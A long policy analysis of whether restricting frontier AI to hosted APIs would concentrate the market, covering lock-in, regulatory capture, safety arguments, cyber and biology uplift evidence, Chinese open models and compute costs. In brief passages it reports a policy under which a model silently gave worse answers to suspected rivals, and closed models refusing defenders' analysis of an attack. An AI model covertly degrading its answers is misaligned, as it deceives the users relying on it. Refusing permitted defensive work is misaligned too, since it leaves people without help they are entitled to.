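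Some of the challengers that a mandate would hold back are also very large companies. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will share expensive models without a direct return. Lambert urges Microsoft and Meta to publish weights because free models would increase demand for the other things they sell. Blocking those releases would still deprive small application companies of a supplier, but it would protect some very large companies from competition with others. The third step would fail if developers that published weights could not use their popularity to fund the next model, while newcomers that sold only hosted access kept gaining market share.

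### What customers lose

The letter's signatories write that companies want to know they will not become "locked into a single provider" or lose what they have learned while using a model. A company that has the weights can keep using the same version for years, while an API customer can do so only if the developer allows it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, argues in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) that open-weight models constrain prices even if they don't outperform the frontier laboratories' models, as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit".

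*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes one way lock-in could develop. In its mathematical model, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its foundation model, which another company adapts for an application. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt the foundation model more cheaply. Later, an entrant offers a competing foundation model. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt but can make the entrant's easier to adopt, so under some conditions the established developer restricts openness to keep the company from switching. An API-only mandate would legally impose a similar restriction on both the established developer and the entrant.

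In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives a recent example of what a customer cannot control. He recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. If customers had downloaded the model's weights, nobody could have changed its answers remotely.

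The evidence that customers are reluctant to switch supports the claim about lock-in but raises a problem for the rest of the argument. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* infers substantial switching costs from users' persistent willingness to pay several times the price of open models. But if customers will pay that much more to stay, open models were not restraining the incumbents much, and removing them would change less than the first two steps imply. Critics can respond by distinguishing between existing and new customers. A company that has already built its software around Claude may be stuck, while one choosing its first model can still compare prices. In that case, a mandate would mostly harm new customers.

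Easy switching between hosted models would count against the fourth step. If a company could replace Claude with GPT in an afternoon and get much the same results, it would not need the weights to be able to leave its supplier. It still could not freeze a version or keep its data entirely to itself, and some buyers care more about those things than about price. Brookings adds that cars and search-and-rescue drones need models on board because a distant server would respond too slowly. A rule confined to frontier models would hardly affect these uses, since anything small enough to run on a drone is likely to fall well below the threshold.

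### Who writes the thresholds and tests

Few people can tell legislators when a model becomes dangerous or what a reasonable safeguard looks like, and most of those with experience work at companies that sell hosted models. AI Frontiers argues that the law gives developers little guidance beyond disputed frameworks, opaque thresholds and customs largely set by closed developers. Exemptions for cheaper models help small developers, but they create a "regulatory cliff" where an open model that crosses the threshold suddenly faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. SB 1047, for example, would have compared open developers with mostly closed peers.

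Lambert expected the same bias in enforcement. Once the government had a right to review models, he wrote, it would probably review open ones more slowly, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because closed companies lobby far more effectively. Open models benefit many businesses a little, and he thinks no single company has enough at stake to defend them. Sacks predicted the pressure would come through self-regulation. He called the proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks feared that voluntary AI standards would become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage.

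So far, Washington has done nearly the opposite. In early August, the White House decided how to apply June's executive order on testing before release. In the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), people familiar with the plan said it asked only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them. Open models from American companies were exempt. The guidelines were most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same companies that would benefit under the fifth step of the argument. As of early December, the ban Lambert predicted had not happened either, though a few weeks of his six-month period remained.

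One exemption does not show that incumbents lack influence over technical standards, and the White House can withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. But it is consistent with the history of SB 1047, which was repeatedly amended to meet objections from open-weight developers and their allies. If governments keep settling disputes over thresholds and tests in favour of open developers, the fifth step is wrong. The step would be supported if a government adopted a leading company's test over open developers' objections and the open developers' models then failed it.

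### Masnick's charge against Anthropic

Masnick accuses Anthropic of seeking the results of a ban on open-weight models without calling for one, and parodies its position as wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". In its post, Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. It supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

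Techdirt treats the three differently. Masnick accepts that chip controls are not aimed at a business model. He mainly objects to the distillation proposal, which he says adds nothing to safety because a test would find a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it. That is a good reply to worries about misuse by criminals, but Amodei's stated reason is that distillation helps authoritarian governments build stronger models than their supply of chips would allow. A release test would not stop a government from using such a model in secret. The proposal would still hurt Anthropic's cheaper rivals, as Masnick says, but it would apply equally to closed and open Chinese models, and would not affect an open model trained without distillation.

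Lambert, writing before Amodei's post, made a stronger accusation. He called the campaign over distillation "the definition of regulatory capture" because Anthropic would gain so much from a government ban on the Chinese companies it accused. He also argued that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it claims, the company ought to be able to secure its own API. Neither point is conclusive, because Lambert infers capture from benefit alone, and even a very capable model may be unable to tell a customer who is copying it from one who is merely using it heavily.

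Of Anthropic's proposals, mandatory testing comes closest to an API-only mandate. Masnick objects mainly to the cost, predicting that compulsory tests could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. In its post, Anthropic speaks well of proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from startups and academia, which would answer much of that objection. But in June, Axios reported, the company had also proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests. If the testers judged hosted models with their safeguards and open models without them, Anthropic's proposals would amount to an API-only mandate, but only for models with dangerous capabilities. That is narrower than Masnick's charge, though it would matter a great deal if most future frontier models turned out to be dangerous.

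### Concentration as a safety risk

Some critics also argue that an API-only mandate would make AI less safe by concentrating control over it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest scholarly case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as bans on open weights. They argue that these policies reduce competition, and that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread among computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows.

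They also argue that a society relying on restricted access will be badly prepared when the restriction fails because someone leaks the weights or a rival country catches up. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the same institute, estimates that publicly available models trail the frontier by months at most. If restrictions delay access by only that long, they would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They add that seriously enforcing nonproliferation would mean limiting API access to capable models as well. On that view, an API-only mandate would concentrate the market while still giving anyone with an account access to dangerous capabilities.

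Closed models can fail too. Lambert points out that a group on Discord got into Anthropic's Mythos while the company was still restricting it to a small private test. Brookings describes a different problem, which arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then used a version of GLM-5.2, which it could run without those refusals. The case shows why defenders may want an open model available. It is weaker evidence against a frontier-only mandate, since GLM-5.2 was near the level at which Lambert expected the ceiling to be set, and closed developers could relax their safeguards for vetted defenders.

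Open release does not guarantee a variety of models. Masnick hopes an open model will become common infrastructure, as Linux did. If thousands of companies built on the same weights, they could all inherit the same flaw, and no developer could repair every copy at once. For this risk, the number of independently trained models in wide use matters more than whether their weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor's point would fail if open release left most companies on one or two base models, or if attackers did more harm with open weights than defenders prevented.

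Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research requires. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). A law could require closed developers to admit outside researchers, but those researchers would depend on whoever decided who qualified. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier". He objected to Anthropic's policy on competing systems mainly because the company assumed the choice was its to make, and less because he thought it chose badly. His objection is partly a judgement about who should hold power, which evidence about prices cannot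 settle.

Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and does not conclude that developers should publish everything. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own computing power and access to the best models. An API-only mandate could allow for such a commons if it let qualified institutions hold the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting competition, including through open releases, but concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

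## The argument that safety justifies concentrated access

Someone can believe that an API-only mandate would concentrate the market and still support it. Nobody can recall released weights, monitor their use or reliably prevent their misuse, so supporters want any model that could help cause mass harm, such as starting a pandemic or disabling a power grid, to stay on hosted servers, even if only a few firms then control such models. They consider the added safety worth higher prices and fewer suppliers. Whether they are right depends on how much danger a release would add and whether one country's rule helps when developers elsewhere can publish similar weights.

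### Where the argument comes from

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An API gives customers the tool without the file, so they cannot retrain the model to get around the developer's limits. Shevlane compares this to DNA synthesis laboratories, which screen orders in case a customer wants to make a weapon.

Publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem of misuse. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate responses. The release was unusable on its own, but anyone who found replacement code online could use the full model. Shevlane concludes that a developer cannot pick out information that is useful only for good purposes.

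A year later, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to the most capable models. Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected the opposite for AI, because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and a developer that fixes one cannot make everyone replace the old copy, which criminals have good reason to keep. Criminals can also fine-tune a model to add dangerous abilities it lacked on release, so tests of the original may understate the risk. The paper recommends a thorough risk assessment before each release, and keeping the riskiest models closed at least until society has better defences. It does not claim that any model of 2023 was too dangerous to publish.

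Both papers respond to the worry about concentrated power. Shevlane argues that publishing weights gives each person the freedom to use a technology but no say in how anyone else uses it, and that people who already have power may gain the most. An employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss, however widely available it is. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, so that companies would not have to be trusted to set them. Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with members chosen by lot, and a special share that would let a public committee outvote all other shareholders.

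Most of these ideas change who makes decisions about a model without giving its owner any competition. A company with a citizens' oversight board can still charge more because it lacks rivals. But Shevlane also proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers under common rules. A small laboratory could then sell hosted access without building its own infrastructure, which would lower one of the barriers that critics of a mandate describe.

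The safety case also depends on hosts noticing misuse. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist use of AI, lists the ability to see misuse among the advantages of hosting. But developers miss a good deal of it. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying a model's answers is different from planning an attack, but it shows that people can use a hosted model for a long time under false names.

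### Amodei's position in July 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most prominent person now making a version of this argument, though he does not call for an API-only mandate. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, he denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that he most fears an authoritarian government building more powerful models than the United States does and using them for military superiority or repression. He argued that open release is irrelevant to that danger because the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

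His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights "potentially present a higher risk" of these harms, for the reasons Shevlane and Seger gave. He proposes mandatory testing of both open and closed models. Whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He suggests that open models might become safer if they are trained in separate modules, an approach that Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched.

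Amodei agreed with much of the open letter defending open weights, but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even if everything went well.

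Stout uses computer security to argue the opposite. He says billions of devices need protection that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot provide, but a free model that runs locally could check for phishing and review logs. He notes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason. Both sides could be right about their own examples, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for models that help with biology than for models that help with hacking.

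Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, including a Chinese open-weight one, be sold or used in the United States only if it passes tests for cyber risks, bioweapons and loss of human control.

### Is mandatory testing a mandate under another name?

Amodei had described the proposed powers in more detail a month before, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

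Only the first of those powers would work on open weights, so a careful regulator would want more proof before allowing a developer to publish weights than before allowing an API. The test could then amount to an API-only mandate even if an open and a closed model scored the same. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted "to lock in its own dominance".

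Supporters of testing can concede that the rule treats open models differently and still defend it. If released weights are harder to control, the different treatment is based on danger rather than business model. A closed developer could also fail if its safeguards were weak or its model behaved dangerously on its own. An open developer could pass by building a model that lacks the dangerous ability, an option that an API-only mandate would deny it. Seger and colleagues give an early example of this approach. Users could easily switch off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.0, an open image generator, so its developer removed inappropriate content from the training data of later versions.

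This reply's strength depends on whether developers can remove a dangerous ability without ruining the model. If they can, many open models would pass mandatory testing. Otherwise, testing would keep the best open models off the market almost as effectively as a ban. Amodei's proposal limits the government's blocking power to the four named dangers and asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but neither safeguard would help an open developer whose model genuinely failed the tests.

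### Marginal risk and the decision to monitor

A test can show that a model is dangerous without measuring its marginal risk, which is the risk its release would add beyond that already posed by closed models, existing open models and other tools. If an attacker can use a search engine to find the same instructions the model would give, withholding the model's weights does not keep the attacker from getting them.

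The idea was central to the US government's main study of the subject, which President Biden commissioned in October 2023 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with widely available weights than for similar models without them.
- It is greater for these powerful models than for weaker models and for technology such as internet search.
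- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024), written after the agency reviewed 332 public comments, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for action and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. The measurements it called for included the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one.

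The agency acknowledged that waiting for evidence is risky. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might arrive only after publication. The third condition is also a problem because once one developer publishes a dangerous model, every later release of an equally dangerous model looks harmless by comparison. NTIA warned against reading the test that way, and wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

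### Evidence on hacking

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly published a study of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking.

In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours to break into completely. Of the 32 steps in the attack, K3 completed 17 on average, GLM-5.2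 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

By NTIA's standard, K3 added some risk over the best earlier open model and, in raw ability, none over closed models. But the institutes tested the American models with safeguards off to see what they could do, and the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal would therefore be choosing between K3 and a rival with its safeguards on, and the evaluation did not measure how much those safeguards reduce the rival's ability. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so one success in ten there does not mean K3 could break into a well-run company.

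Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, was a rare test of whether a developer can remove a dangerous ability before release. As the company trained its models further, their hacking skills had improved along with their general coding. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement in hacking to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in later training. For the new model, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of each program.

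A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the original K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is evidence against the idea that an open developer could pass a strict hacking test by cleaning its data. Finding flaws in software is close to what a good programmer does, so a model that codes well may be able to hack well without special training. A strict enough test could then restrict the best open coding models to their developers' servers. Biology may be easier to separate from coding, since a coding assistant does not need to know how to grow a virus.

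The same figures show how measuring marginal risk can mislead. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro added nothing to the hacking ability already available. A regulator that compared each new model only with existing open ones would have approved K3.1 Pro. Yet the best score among these open models rose from a third of the tasks to more than four-fifths in about three months.

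Moonshot instead compares its models with closed ones. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports that the company said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, open developers may release more capable models whenever closed models improve, whether or not defenders have caught up. But defenders get some warning because they can use the closed models first.

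### Evidence on biology

The evidence on biological misuse is thinner and points to a smaller danger, at least for older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without instructions on laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out which materials to use. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

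Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

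The trial compared model use with internet use, as the definition of marginal risk requires. It tested the models without classifiers, which makes the result relevant to open models, whose users can remove such protections. The result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models enabled novices to make viruses. But only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and none of the participants was a trained biologist with a specific plan. The models are also more than a year old. Participants struggled most with designing DNA sequences, where the models often gave wrong answers, and a better model might remove that obstacle. The trial gives little reason to have withheld the weights of a 2025 model, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model released at the end of 2026.

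### Kimi K3 and weights released abroad

An American API-only mandate would apply to American developers, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed how quickly foreign developers can publish comparable models. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broad ranking of text models when it launched on 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The launch shook financial markets and revived a dispute inside the Trump administration.

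Officials had already looked for ways to restrict Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four of them:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach
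- using rules on domestic supply chains against the models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. After K3, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says the officials backed off after technology companies protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. August's voluntary testing framework left the question of Chinese models far from resolved, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

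Amodei opposed a ban on American use of these models because it would not stop the people he was worried about. "Bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," he wrote. A bank in Ohio would obey the ban and delete its copy of Kimi, while a ransomware gang would keep using it. The ban would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, though it might serve other purposes, such as protecting government data or punishing the alleged theft of American technology.

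An API-only mandate does somewhat better, because it can stop a dangerous American model from becoming available to anyone. That helps only while no foreign developer has published an equivalent. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. As long as that is true, most of what an American mandate withheld would already be available from China.

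### An illustration: how long the safety gain lasts

Suppose an American developer is ready to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but a mandate delays publication by T months. A foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after L months. Attackers get that level of capability once either model is published, so the safety gain lasts for the shorter of T and L. In a hypothetical case where T is 24 and L is 6, the mandate delays attackers by 6 months. For the remaining 18 months, the American developer still cannot publish, although attackers can use the foreign model.

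The effect on customers depends on what else the government does.

| Rule | Attackers lack equivalent weights for | American customers lack equivalent open weights for |
|---|---|---|
| American mandate alone | 6 months | 6 months |
| American mandate, plus a ban on American use of foreign weights | 6 months | 24 months |
| Global agreement that every developer obeys | 24 months | 24 months |

Adding a ban on foreign weights quadruples the time that customers go without an open alternative and adds nothing to safety, which quantifies Amodei's objection. A global agreement quadruples that time too, but it also quadruples the safety gain by raising L to at least 24. It would do the most to keep dangerous weights from attackers. But it would also remove the foreign competition that limits the harm from a purely American mandate, and so give incumbents as much protection as the ban. Anyone who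 supports the agreement for safety has to accept that protection or find another way to keep prices down.

Six months may be an overestimate. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's lag at "just a few months", and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days, though it still trailed the best closed models on another index. Those lags are measured from the release of a closed American model, whereas L is measured from the day an American developer would have published open weights. If a foreign model arrives six months after the closed one, and the American developer would have waited four months to publish, L is only two months, and if the foreign model arrives before the developer would have published, the mandate gains nothing.

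Policy can change L too. This helps explain Amodei's support for chip controls and for action against distillation, since both would slow the foreign developers that American release rules cannot reach. A mandate might also lengthen L slightly by depriving those developers of American weights to build on. But the White House says Moonshot learned from Anthropic's Fable, a hosted model, so keeping weights on a server does not stop others from catching up.

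The value of a few months' delay also depends on what defenders can do in that time. Companies with early access to a hosted model could find and fix many of the flaws that a later open model would expose. Six months would help much less against an engineered virus, since Amodei estimates that a defence would take years. The justification for withholding weights is thus strongest in biology, but a short delay also achieves the least there, so international agreement matters most in that field.

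Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include the Chinese Communist Party, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Beijing has shown some interest in its own controls. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. AsiaOne reported that in October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that search for software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. If officials applied those rules to the published weights of general models such as Kimi, the rules would lengthen L without a treaty.

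Even an imperfect agreement could help. If a laboratory outside it published an equivalent model in month 15, the gain would be 15 months, two and a half times the gain from the American mandate alone.

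## The argument that compute costs, not release rules, concentrate the market

People who defend hosted access on safety grounds often accept that it would concentrate the market. Others defend frontier rules by arguing that the market is concentrated because training the best models costs so much, not because of the rules, and that a well-drawn rule can burden the leading companies more than those trying to catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this case for mandatory testing in August 2026, and only part of his argument applies to an API-only mandate.

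### Amodei's exchange with Baker and Sacks

The exchange began on the All-In podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily meet.

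In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei wrote that choosing between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely is a "false choice". He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", mainly because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power on them. If that pattern holds, the company that can spend the most will tend to have the best model, whatever the rules on releasing weights. He thinks open weights help a little, but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

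He also argued that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the leaders and help their challengers. His examples were California's SB 53 (with its $500 million revenue threshold) and SB 1047 (with its training-cost threshold), and federal tests that are more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. He somewhat overstated the point about SB 53. Its revenue threshold spares smaller companies the heavier duties, but a small developer that trains a model above the law's compute threshold still has to publish a report on it.

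Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn recounts that Sacks predicted long waits for testing and approval, which would put the US at a disadvantage to China because China would not adopt the same constraints. Sacks said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

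Whether a testing queue entrenches incumbents depends on how long each developer waits. Suppose an open model trails the leading closed model by 90 days. If both wait 30 days for a test, the gap stays at 90 days. If the leader waits 30 days and the open model 10, as Amodei's approach might allow, the gap shrinks to 70. If the leader waits 30 days and the open model 60, as Nathan Lambert's prediction of slower reviews suggests might happen, the gap grows to 120. Even equal waits can hurt a newcomer more, because an established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

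Amodei supports testing open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier", so a challenger would also lose the advantage of lighter tests just as it began to threaten the leaders. He also cites an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's preferred version would slow the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up. That would help challengers, though it might also save the leaders some of the cost of racing one another.

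Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. He concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison fits testing rules better than an API-only mandate, which would be more like letting restaurants sell meals but forbidding them to share recipes. Opening a restaurant also costs far less than training a frontier model.

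### What it costs to reach the frontier

The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Poleg's chart runs to July 2026 and relies on uncertain estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which would make them too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations.

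*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that can afford one huge run may therefore still be unable to afford the failed experiments it needs to learn which run to attempt.

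Total computing budgets are larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

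By these figures, only about five developers were competing at the largest scale, although a few other very rich companies could presumably join them. But a newcomer would not need $50 billion to start. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve roughly a billion users, and a newcomer with fewer customers would spend less on serving them.

Following the leading AI developers costs much less than being one of them. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese companies each spent far less than OpenAI on computing power for research over periods of about a year in 2024 and 2025. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. One explanation is that a follower can skip many failed experiments by reading published research, studying a leader's model or training on its outputs, but the evidence for this is mixed. MiniMax put a larger share of its research computing into final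 runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if it had less to discover for itself, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

High costs therefore explain why few developers lead the market better than they explain why few would follow closely. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the frontier to alarm American officials. If followers can stay within a few months of the frontier for a fraction of the cost, a rule on what they may release can still matter a good deal to customers.

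Amodei's claim that open weights merely give power to whoever has the chips also needs qualifying. He says the companies with the chips are roughly the frontier laboratories, and perhaps hardware providers. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. An open model could therefore run on plenty of hardware that the leading laboratories do not control. That would move some power to cloud companies, which are also few and very large, but customers could at least choose among them.

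### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Amodei's claim about exemptions is easiest to test on a bill with detailed thresholds, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and it would be a national law on catastrophic risks from AI. Its Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that an Anthropic draft bill that later leaked was a variation on the *FRONTIER Act*.

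Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee session on the bill and new language on containing models. A revised version appeared in December. The thresholds and duties below come from the July text.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially changed model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
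| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a government-licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

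Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms. To enter a higher tier, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, and the bill includes affiliated companies' revenue and spending in the totals.

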